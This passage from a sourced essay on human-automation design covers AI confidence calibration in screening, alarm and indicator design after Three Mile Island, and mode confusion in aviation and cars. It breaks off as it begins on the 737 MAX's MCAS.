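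Even so, halving the number of readers for nine in ten examinations did no detectable harm and saved scarce specialists' time. This is good evidence for sorting examinations by risk, but only in a cautious form, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of 31,301 women that went further by counting examinations the AI rated low-risk as normal without a human reading them. Reading work fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

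Screening also shows why a designer can't always compare V(x) with max(x, 1 − x) directly. Only about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that turned up at screening or in the interval, so a machine that cleared everybody would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every cancer. Where one kind of error is much worse, the designer has to compare the person and the machine on a score that gives it more weight, for instance by counting a missed cancer as equal to 100 needless recalls.

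### When the machine should not decide alone

The rule treats max(x, 1 − x) as the machine's real accuracy, which is wrong if the machine is overconfident. Suppose an AI gives 0.95 on a set of cases where the answer is yes only 75% of the time, and people who see that figure are right 85% of the time. The designer compares 95% with 85% and automates the cases, which makes accuracy ten percentage points lower than if those people had decided. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by correcting GPT-4o's raw scores against statements with known answers. They also found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5% when they asked it to state a probability in words, instead of calculating one from the likelihood it gave to "true" and "false" as its next word.

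An update to the AI can undo the correction. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography AI on the same examinations. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that kept its threshold at 10 after the update would be changing its policy without having decided to.

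Unfamiliar cases are harder to guard against, because a model that is well calibrated on past cases may not be on new ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model already in use in hospitals. On outside data it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and nobody had noticed in routine use that its risk estimates had drifted. Selective automation makes such drift easier to miss, because nobody looks at the cases the machine handles alone. One remedy is to have people check a random sample of those cases. If careful checkers find no errors in 300, the machine's error rate on such cases is probably below 1%. That check covers only the kinds of case that have already arrived, so anything unlike the calibration data should go to a person even when the machine's confidence score is high. People who see only the cases the machine passes on may lose skill on the rest,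 which is another reason to keep measuring V(x).

Some decisions have to stay with a person, however well the machine performs. The law may require it, or there may be no agreed right answer to measure performance against. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had to decide everything did best when they saw the AI's estimate, and three rounded figures worked as well as exact ones. Keeping every decision with people still scored 2.6 points lower than the best sorting policy. With GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates, the calculated difference is 3.7 points.

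## Designing indicators and alarms

The crew at Three Mile Island relied on a single red lamp, labelled "Light on – RC-RV2 open" after the valve's code, to tell whether the relief valve was open. The lamp came on when the control system sent the valve an electrical signal to open and went out when the system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve moved. The plant had installed the lamp in response to an incident a year earlier in which the valve stuck open.

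| Signal sent | Position of the valve | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | On |
| Open | Stuck closed | On |
| Close | Closed | Off |
| Close | Stuck open | Off |

The lamp looks the same whether or not the valve moves. A dark lamp could also mean a dead bulb. Malone and colleagues found that most of the plant's indicators had one bulb and no way to test it. Bulbs in the push-button lights were so awkward to change that operators generally waited for a shutdown.

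A sensor on the valve would distinguish the two "off" cases, but an operator also needs to know the command. An open relief valve was normal at 4:00:45, because the pressure was high, but ten seconds later it was a leak. The panel should therefore display the measured state beside the commanded one. The operator can then see when they disagree, and a simple circuit can sound an alarm if they differ for longer than the valve takes to move.

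Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a US military standard quoted by Malone and colleagues already required a change in a display to signify "changes in functional status rather than results of control actuation alone". It also forbade using a light going out to show that something was ready or complete. After the accident, the President's Commission recommended that plants consider indicators that show the actual position of valves.

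Position sensors can also fail, so measuring the effect of a valve's position is a useful third check. The plant had no display of flow through the relief valve's drain pipe. The gauges for the drain tank were on a panel outside the main operating area, and no chart recorded their readings, so an operator who walked over could not see whether they had been rising.

The displays for the backup water supply to the steam generators had the same fault. Closed valves were blocking the water, and the crew could see that the pumps were running but had no display of the flow. About an hour and a half into the accident, an operator sent more water to a steam generator that the crew had shut off, while the other one boiled dry. Malone and colleagues argue that he probably used the wrong control, because the A and B controls for one set of valves were in the opposite order from those for another set.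 A flow display would have exposed either mistake.

### What the crew could see

The control room had 1,900 displays on its upright panels. An operator shorter than 95% of men, standing at the front panels, could not see 503 of those displays. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. The vibration gauges for the main cooling pumps were seven feet above the floor and about 20 feet from the pump controls. Some paper charts recorded up to 72 readings each.

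More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. According to the President's Commission, the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the plant's designers had recognised this danger but not resolved it. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. One shift supervisor testified that even in normal running, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. The crew therefore had to notice any new alarm among dozens they were used to seeing lit.

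Malone and colleagues also visited Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, two plants of the same age as Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island's designers had tried to give operators as much information as possible. The designers of the other two plants had moved some information to computer printouts, and Calvert Cliffs also had many controls in side rooms, with one summary alarm for each system there. Malone and colleagues think fewer alarms probably make patterns easier to see. This is plausible, but they compared the panels and did not test crews on the same accident.

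Despite all these displays, none showed that the water in the cooling loop was turning to steam. The crew had gauges for pressure and temperature, but boiling depends on both:

margin before boiling = boiling point at the measured pressure − measured temperature

Between about 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the water in the loop was at roughly 550°F (288°C). At the loop's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at nearly 650°F, almost 100 degrees higher. But the pressure had fallen to 1,015 pounds per square inch, where water boils at about 548°F, so there was no margin left. To see this, an operator had to read the temperature and pressure, then look up or remember the boiling point at that pressure. A display that subtracted the water's temperature from its boiling point would have reached zero about six minutes into the accident, while the pressurizer gauge still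 made it look as if there was too much water.

### Why most alarms can be false

Better sensors do not by themselves solve the problem of too many alarms, because serious faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly reports a fault on 1% of normal checks, and there is one fault in every 10,000 checks. A million checks include 100 faults and 999,900 normal readings. The detector gives 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

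99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about one in 100. In general, if p is the share of checks with a fault, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, f has to be tiny too. For half of its alarms to be true, this detector could give a false alarm on only about one in 10,000 normal checks.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more faults. If the readings follow the standard bell curves, cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 lowers the hit rate from 99% to about 82%. Keeping the original threshold and requiring two detectors to agree works better, provided that their errors are independent. Together they would catch 98% of faults, and about half of their alarms would be true. The benefit would be much smaller if the two sensors shared a power supply or a faulty pipe.

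Malone and colleagues report that ordinary turbine shutdowns had sometimes lowered the pressure enough to trigger emergency injection, and that operators were used to bypassing it. An automatic start on the morning of the accident was therefore weaker evidence of a leak to the crew than the system's designers probably intended.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), while missed problems tend to reduce reliance because people start checking for themselves.

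Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested both kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Student pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An alert warned them of likely conflicts but was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms for one group of 12 pilots, while a second group of 12 got four false alarms for every miss.

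The second group's sensitivity to conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the first group, and their steering error was 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots spent less time checking the traffic display when they could trust that no alert meant no conflict. The cry-wolf effect was small, slowing responses by about a second, and only when the steering was easy or the alert had three levels.

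This is moderate evidence that misses can do more harm than false alarms. The groups were small, and Wickens and Colcombe cannot fully explain such a large gain in accuracy. The result also applies only to fairly trustworthy alarms. About 70% of the second group's alerts were true, compared with 1% in the calculation above, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to systems where most alerts are false. They cite evidence that well over half the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

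The form of the alert also mattered. In the first group, pilots detected conflicts much better with a spoken alert than with a coloured border, and steered equally well with both. In the second group, which heard more alerts, detection was only marginally better with speech and steering was slightly worse, though both differences could be due to chance. Sound is good at interrupting people, so designers should save it for alarms that justify an interruption.

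### Ranking alarms and limiting their number

Alarms in a control room also compete for operators' attention. Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities* (1994), describes how control-room engineers quickly decide whether to ignore an alarm, watch it, try a quick fix or investigate. He cites experiments in which people dealing with one fault would not act on another. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor and one operator spent most of the first hour on the steam generators and their water supply, while the relief valve kept leaking.

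Industry standards now aim to limit how much of an operator's time alarms take up. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191. These targets apply to large process plants with a central control room, such as refineries.

| Measure, per operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of new alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
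| Largest number of new alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms lit for about a day or more | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical equipment, has since published a new edition of IEC 62682, where designers can check the current figures.

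When a control room has many alarms, each one must have a very low false alarm rate. If each of Three Mile Island's 750 alarms made one check a minute and 1% of checks gave a false alarm, operators would get an average of 75 false alarms every ten minutes. To reduce that average to one, each alarm could give a false signal no more than about once every five days.

A team reviews every alarm and records why it exists. An alarm should mean that the operator has to do something, so a signal that calls for no action belongs on an ordinary display. The team also ranks the alarms so that about 80% of those that sound are low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for only a limited time because it may become important later. Engineers can also suppress alarms that are bound to sound in a known situation.

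The limit of one alarm in ten minutes is based on roughly how long an operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. The IChemE Safety Centre reports that companies in several industries have found these measures useful, but it cites no trial showing that they prevent accidents. Averages can also hide the period that matters. A plant could spend nearly 88 hours a year in alarm floods and still meet the 1% target, while the relief valve at Three Mile Island leaked for less than two and a half hours. An assessor should therefore look first at the worst ten minutes.

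Ranking alarms also depends on someone foreseeing which signals will matter. It might have alerted the crew to the water in the sump sooner, but they noticed the hot drain pipe more than once and explained it away.

### A graded alarm that disappointed

A likelihood alarm gives graded warnings, such as "possible" and "probable", instead of only sounding or staying silent. In theory this should help the operator, because it passes on more of the detector's reading.

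Wickens and Colcombe compared a plain alert with a graded one, which had an extra middle level for near misses. The extra level gave no general benefit, though they had expected it to help pilots divide their attention. In the first group, steering error was 7% higher with the graded alert. In the second, pilots using the graded alert detected conflicts less well when the steering was hard.

One possible reason is that the extra level gave pilots more to interpret but hardly made the strongest warning more reliable. In the first group's trials, 81% of top-level alerts were true, compared with 78% of plain alerts, and in the second group's trials the figures were 71% and 72%. Middle-level alerts were true about half the time, so they prompted pilots to look without indicating what to expect.

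The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular alarm than against graded alarms in general. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment in which a likelihood alarm helped people who were also busy with a difficult task. A designer who wants to use a likelihood alarm should first check that its levels differ clearly in how often they are correct, and that operators would respond differently to each level.

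### The displays required after 1979

US regulators responded to the accident mainly by requiring better information. According to *Task I.D*, the NRC's record of this work, every commercial nuclear plant in the country had to review its control-room design. Plants cooled by pressurised water, like Three Mile Island, had to develop a way to detect the water level in the reactor. The NRC also revised its guidance on instruments for tracking an accident. Plants also had to install a safety parameter display system, which shows the most important readings on one screen.

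The new screen was meant to solve the problem of readings scattered across 1,900 displays, but early versions often worked poorly. NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) describes a survey of six plants. Five had declared their systems operational, but two of those five systems did not work. Three of the six plants had systems with serious reliability problems, and three had systems that displayed invalid data or alarms that could mislead users. Staff at one plant said the system had never run for 24 hours without a failure. Some operators said they would not use theirs under any circumstances.

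The causes were often mundane. Some plants changed an alarm's threshold without updating the display's software. At one, people outside the control room routinely changed or interrupted the displays without the crew's knowledge. At another, some commands took several minutes, although the NRC had observed that users generally assume a system has broken down if it takes more than ten seconds to respond. Six plants are a small sample, but a later NRC evaluation of 57 reactors also found that a large percentage of designs did not meet the agency's requirements.

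These results show that plants installed the display badly, but not how much a good one would help. The operators who refused to use an unreliable display acted sensibly. A designer therefore has to budget for maintaining a safety display and should involve operators in its design, since the NRC found that distrust was worse where operators had little say.

The NRC considered requiring older plants to install indicators showing when someone had switched off or misaligned a safety system. Such indicators might have revealed the closed valves in Three Mile Island's backup water supply. The NRC estimated that installation would cost $644,500 per plant and assumed that operator errors would fall by about 2% on average, though it acknowledged that the real improvement could be very different. It closed the question without adding a requirement.

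### Confidence scores and explanations from AI

A confidence score is also an indicator, and it can have the same fault as the valve lamp. When a language model writes that it is 95% sure, the figure is just more generated text, and nobody has measured how often such answers are right. A designer can instead show how often past answers with the same score were correct. The source of the score also matters, since GPT-4o did worse in the fact-checking experiment when it stated its probabilities in words.

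The rule applies even more directly to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent's message that it has paid a bill corresponds to the signal sent to the valve. The measured state is the entry in the bank's records. The person supervising the agent needs to see both the message and the entry.

An alarm for rare events should show users what share of its past warnings were true, rather than its overall accuracy. The detector in the calculation above is right on 99% of its checks, but 99% of its alarms are false. An AI that screens for fraud or dangerous requests can have the same problem.

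Finer scores do not necessarily help either. The fact-checkers did no better with exact estimates than with rounded ones, and Moehring's radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain estimates. Like the pilots' middle alert, a score near 50% needs interpreting but gives people little reason to prefer either answer. It may be more useful as a trigger for another test or a second opinion.

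An explanation helps people catch errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. When CORA, the dermatology system tested in 2026, contradicted a physician who was right, its citations may have exposed CORA's error in about half the cases and helped hide it in the rest.

Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains with explanations, but those gains are averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether an explanation warns people when the AI is wrong. A designer can test this by planting wrong answers and measuring whether people reject more of them with the explanation than without it. The designer should run the same comparison on right answers, since an explanation that makes people doubt everything only adds false alarms.

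## Preventing mode confusion

An accurate reading can still mislead someone who is wrong about the machine's mode. Mode confusion means acting as if the machine were in one mode when it is in another. Sometimes the person makes a slip, such as forgetting to change the mode or pressing the wrong button. At other times the mode changes without a request from anyone, and nobody notices. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that the error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

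The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island is a related case, because a high reading no longer meant plenty of water once the water in the loop boiled. But the plant's physical state had changed, not the mode of any machine, so the crew had no setting to check.

### The number 33 at Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The plane was descending at 3,300 feet a minute with the autopilot on and, as far as investigators could tell, working normally.

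Pilots could set the A320's descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode they chose an angle, and in vertical speed mode they chose a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and small window. An angle of 3.3° appeared as −3.3, while a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as −33, because the window left off the last two zeros. The captain had worked out during the briefing that this approach needed an angle of 3.3°.

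The aircraft was covering the ground at about 170 knots, or 17,200 feet a minute. At that speed, a 3.3° descent loses

17,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 990 feet a minute

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives a normal rate of about 800, which fits a slower approach. The angle that matches the actual rate is

arctan(3,300 / 17,200) ≈ 10.9°

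The aircraft was therefore descending more than three times as steeply as the captain had planned. It started down from 5,000 feet and roughly a minute later hit the mountain at about 2,620 feet. At the planned 3.3°, it would have lost less than 1,000 feet in that time and passed about 1,400 feet above the point of impact.

### How sure the investigators were

The flight recorders did not store the autopilot's mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in each mode. Even at 9.9°, the steepest angle the window could show, angle mode would have produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The recorded data also contained a small jolt at the point where the simulation predicted one for vertical speed mode. The investigators concluded that vertical speed mode was almost certainly active.

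They were much less sure why. They wrote that they could not identify an accident scenario with any certainty, and kept three explanations:

- The crew thought angle mode was active and dialled in 3.3°. They had forgotten to change mode, or had pressed an identical button that switched the altitude display to metres. The investigators considered this "quite probable".
- The crew knew that vertical speed mode was active but dialled in 33 mechanically, because it was the number from the briefing. They considered this "quite probable" too.
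- The mode button failed, or a fault corrupted the selected value on its way to the autopilot. They considered this "not very probable".

Only the first explanation is strictly mode confusion, although the second also depends on one number having two meanings. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that the investigators thought a mix-up of modes "highly probable", which is stronger than the investigators' own wording.

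Known incident rates suggest that a crew error was more likely than a corrupted value. Incident reports suggested that A320 crews confused the modes, and failed to notice for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. By the end of 1992, the A320 had flown 1.4 million hours with one known fault of the kind that corrupts a selected value. Such a fault would also have had to produce, by coincidence, the same digits that the captain had briefed. The mode button could still have failed, which would have left 33 in the window just as forgetting to press it would.

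The investigators could not show that the cockpit's layout had caused the error, but they thought it made confusion more likely, especially for a crew new to the aircraft. The captain had flown the A320 for about 160 hours and the co-pilot for about 60.

### When nobody chooses the new mode

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco airport. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

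According to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, the pilot flying wanted to descend faster but selected a mode that made the aircraft climb, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots at 90 feet when the monitoring pilot called out the speed and added power.

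The NTSB found that the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if the switches for both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. Some Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both off and then one back on, but this crew switched them in an order that never left both off together.

The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, because Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described it inadequately and so made a mode error more likely. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana argued that Boeing should also have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed after entering HOLD. Both positions are reasonable, since three pilots should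 have been watching the airspeed, but a pilot who pulls back the levers to descend is not choosing to turn off speed protection.

The navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* changed mode without anyone operating a control. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the next day with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

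About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The NTSB (1997) found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect this change, so it stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. An error of 17 miles over some 33 hours is about half a mile an hour, which is hard to notice on the open sea.

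As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres (NTSB, 1995). Once the receiver had switched modes, the autopilot was comparing two dead-reckoning estimates that ignored the same current, which is the extreme case of two checks with correlated errors.

The change did produce some warning signs. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* describes a brief alarm that nobody noticed as the ship left harbour, and a small "DR" on the receiver's display. The depth alarm could also have revealed the error, but RVS (2003), a university research group, notes that the crew had left it at 0 metres instead of the usual 3.

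### What pilots knew about their modes

Accidents cannot show how common such gaps in knowledge are among crews who land safely. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) studied airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route.

They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft reported fewer gaps in their understanding. The replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the system had left vertical speed mode by itself because the chosen rate of climb or descent was pushing the airspeed out of range. The percentages may be too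 high, because only 15% of the pilots replied and those who had been surprised had more reason to do so.

Sarter and Woods then gave 20 pilots an hour's simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events chosen to test their knowledge of the modes. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual events were much harder:

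- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back.
- Only three knew all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's signals. Seven knew none.
- Only five could name both of the main mode indications to expect during take-off.
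- When the signal that guides the descent failed, some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which its indications had vanished.

The last result supports the old military rule against using a light going out as a signal. The first result is less alarming than it looks, because the pilots only described what they would do. Three of the 16 corrected themselves when asked about the autothrottle, and a pilot who felt the throttles move might react in time. Some of the others could describe the autothrottle's behaviour afterwards but had not applied that knowledge when they needed it. Because of this "inert knowledge", as Sarter and Woods call it, a written exam can overstate how well a crew understands its modes.

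The sample was small and the aircraft is now an old design, so the percentages do not apply to current cockpits. But Barshi, citing research from 1989 to 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with automation that surprises the people supervising it.

### Finding the traps on paper

Ordinary testing can easily miss a mode trap. Before the authorities approved the A320, observers watched crews on 50 real and 20 simulated flights and recorded 97 errors. They attributed no misunderstanding of the modes to the unfamiliar cockpit. Seventy flights are far too few to reveal an error that goes unnoticed once in 100,000 hours.

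A designer can look for traps more directly by drawing the machine as a set of states, with the events that move it between them. The designer then draws the user's simpler model beside it and looks for points where the two diverge. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) applies a similar method to an incident in Degani's own car.

On a rainy night Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some 10 miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the pedal on the exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing. When its speed dropped just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty junction.

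Four states are enough to find the trap. (Andre and Degani use five, because their car also remembers the set speed after braking.)

| State | Who controls the speed | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Switching on leads to Ready |
| Ready | Driver | Pressing "set" leads to Holding |
| Holding | Cruise control | Pressing the accelerator leads to Overridden; braking leads to Ready |
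| Overridden | Driver | Falling to the set speed leads to Holding; braking leads to Ready |

Switching off leads to Off from any state. The driver's model has only two states, "the car controls the speed" and "I control the speed", and in it the car takes over only when the driver presses a button. The designer then runs both models through the same events.

| Event | Machine's state | Driver's model |
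|---|---|---|
| Driver sets 40 mph | Holding | The car controls the speed |
| Driver accelerates to 60 | Overridden | I control the speed |
| Driver releases the pedal | Overridden | I control the speed |
| Speed falls to 40 | Holding | I control the speed |

The two models match on who controls the speed until the last row, so Degani drove 10 miles with no hint of a problem. They differ at the only change of state that needs no action from the driver.

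The designer also has to check what the driver can see. Ready and Overridden looked identical in this car, because the switch was on in both and no light showed that a speed was set. Releasing the pedal in Ready lets the car keep slowing, while in Overridden it leads back to automatic control. When two states look the same but respond differently to the same event, the user has to remember which one the system is in. Andre and Degani point out that this is true even for a driver who understands the system perfectly, so a light showing "40 set" would solve the problem where a better manual would not.

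The same search would flag a feature that Sarter and Woods describe in a 1990 crash at Bangalore. Selecting a lower altitude normally only gave the autopilot a new target. If the aircraft was within 200 feet of the old target, the same action also put the autopilot into a mode that left the engines at idle. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact.

With four machine states and two in the driver's model, there are at most eight combinations to check. A machine with ten independent on-off settings has 1,024 states, so a computer has to do the search. Describing the user's model correctly is harder. Designers know their machine too well to guess what others believe about it, and different users believe different things. It is better to ask people to predict what the machine will do next, as Sarter and Woods did.

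### Partly automated cars

A car that controls both its steering and its speed creates more opportunities for this kind of confusion. If each function can be on or off separately, there are four combinations, but a driver may think of "the system" as either on or off.

Suppose the steering function stops because the lane markings have faded, but the speed control keeps working. On a straight road the car still slows for traffic and speeds up again, so the driver has good reason to think the system is working. The car does what the driver expects until the road bends. A single "assistance on" light would make this worse, because it would stay lit whether or not the steering function was working.

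The cruise control incident shows that the trap is possible, but a single incident can't show how often drivers fall into it. A manufacturer can measure that by pausing a simulated drive just after one function stops, hiding the display, and asking drivers which functions are on and what the car will do at the next bend. The test should include owners who have used the car for months, since familiarity may correct a driver's mistaken idea of how the car works or strengthen it.

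### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is fewer modes, but modes are useful. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a quick method for joining a course at low altitude, where they had little time to look down and type. At high altitude, 11 of the 14 chose to program a descent into the computer. Removing either option would have made some of their work harder. A designer can more safely remove modes people rarely use and side effects nobody asked for, such as the one at Bangalore.

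Machines can also announce mode changes. The A320 drew a box around a new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot could read the letters only when looking within about two degrees of them. An announcement does little for someone who forgot to change the mode, since the missing change produces no signal. Using sound for every change would add to the flood of alarms, so designers should reserve it for changes that remove a protection, such as automatic speed control.

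A device should report its mode to other machines as well as to people. The NTSB (1997) noted that the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver should have been set up to send its mode along with its position. An autopilot that received "dead reckoning" with each position could have sounded an alarm within the first hour of the voyage.

Distinct units and controls help against slips. After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the window to show a rate of descent in full, as −3300, which looks different from −3.3. This would help under either of the investigators' two leading explanations, if the pilot looks at the window. Differently shaped buttons would also make it harder to press the wrong one. Neither change would have helped at San Francisco or on the *Royal Majesty*, where nobody misread a number.

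A display of what the machine will do next could help in all of these cases. *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, from the Commission of Investigation into the Strasbourg crash, called for the selected descent to appear on the pilots' main display and for a study of a side view of the flight path with the high ground marked. Such a forecast has to compare the machine's path with the outside world. If vertical speed mode was active, the A320's steering bars were centred because the aircraft was following its instructions exactly, and pilots read centred bars as "correct".

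Even a clear display helps only if someone looks at it. The A320's vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash, while both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain noticed the aircraft speeding up and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask why it was accelerating.

A designer needs a backstop that works the same way in every mode. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, whatever the autopilot is doing. These systems were coming into use in 1975. According to the FAA, crashes in which a US airline crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground averaged 2.8 a year in the five years before that, and about 0.5 a year from 1975 to 1989. Other improvements may account for part of that fall, but crews said a warning had prevented an accident in 35 of 64 reports to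 a confidential US scheme.

Air Inter had not fitted the system to its A320s. It had tried an early version in the 1970s and decided against it, partly because it gave so many false alarms.

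## Deciding who can override whom

After a ground proximity warning, the pilots decide what to do. An aircraft could instead pull up by itself, but then its designer would have to decide whether the pilots could stop it. A person who can override a machine can correct it when it fails, but can also stop it when it is working properly. A machine that can override a person can likewise prevent a disaster or cause one. Removing either ability to override prevents the helpful overrides along with the harmful ones.

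At Three Mile Island, people overrode a machine that was right. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly overrode pilots who were right.

### The evidence needed to stop injection

The emergency injection pumps had started automatically, and the crew overrode them by cutting the flow. They relied mainly on the pressurizer level. The pumps were there to keep the loop full of liquid water, so the crew should have needed evidence that it was full before cutting the flow. The best evidence available was the temperature. If the water is well below its boiling point, the loop should contain no steam, and the pressurizer level is a fair guide again.

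Dunn, the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who asked for clear instructions 13 months before the accident, had proposed a test of this kind. Dunn (1978), *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, responded to the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, where the level collapsed 20 to 30 minutes after an operator stopped injection. Dunn recommended letting operators stop injection in only two situations. In one, a second set of pumps, which work only at low pressure, had for 10 minutes been supplying more water than emergency injection could. In the other, the pressure had returned to normal and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than usual. By Dunn's figures, that water would be roughly 25 to 45°F below boiling.

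Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) ordered plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to adopt a similar rule. Once low pressure had started emergency injection, operators had to leave it on until one of these was true:

- Both low-pressure pumps were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
- Emergency injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

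If the crew stopped injection under the second condition and then lost the 50-degree margin, they had to restart it. The order also required plants to instruct operators not to rely on pressurizer level alone.

The crew at Three Mile Island would have failed this test by a long way. When Frederick cut the flow, injection had been running for only about two and a half minutes. About a minute and a half later, by the NRC's preliminary timings, the water was at 584°F and 1,350 pounds per square inch, its boiling point at that pressure. An hour into the accident, the water still had no margin below boiling. A crew following the rule would have left the pumps on without needing to know that the relief valve was open.

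Operators need to be able to stop the pumps, because cold water at high pressure can strain a hot steel reactor vessel. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), which covered Westinghouse reactors, therefore told operators not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the vessel.

The 50-degree margin also had to allow for poor instruments. According to the NRC's *Subcooling Criteria for Actuating or Throttling High Pressure Injection*, regulators had accepted the figure on the assumption that the reading could be wrong by 45 degrees, so the true margin could be as small as 5. In 1983 the company running the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced that it planned to cut the margin to 25 degrees. An override threshold has to allow for error in the gauge, so a more accurate gauge can justify a lower threshold.

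### Software that overruled the pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which it read from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

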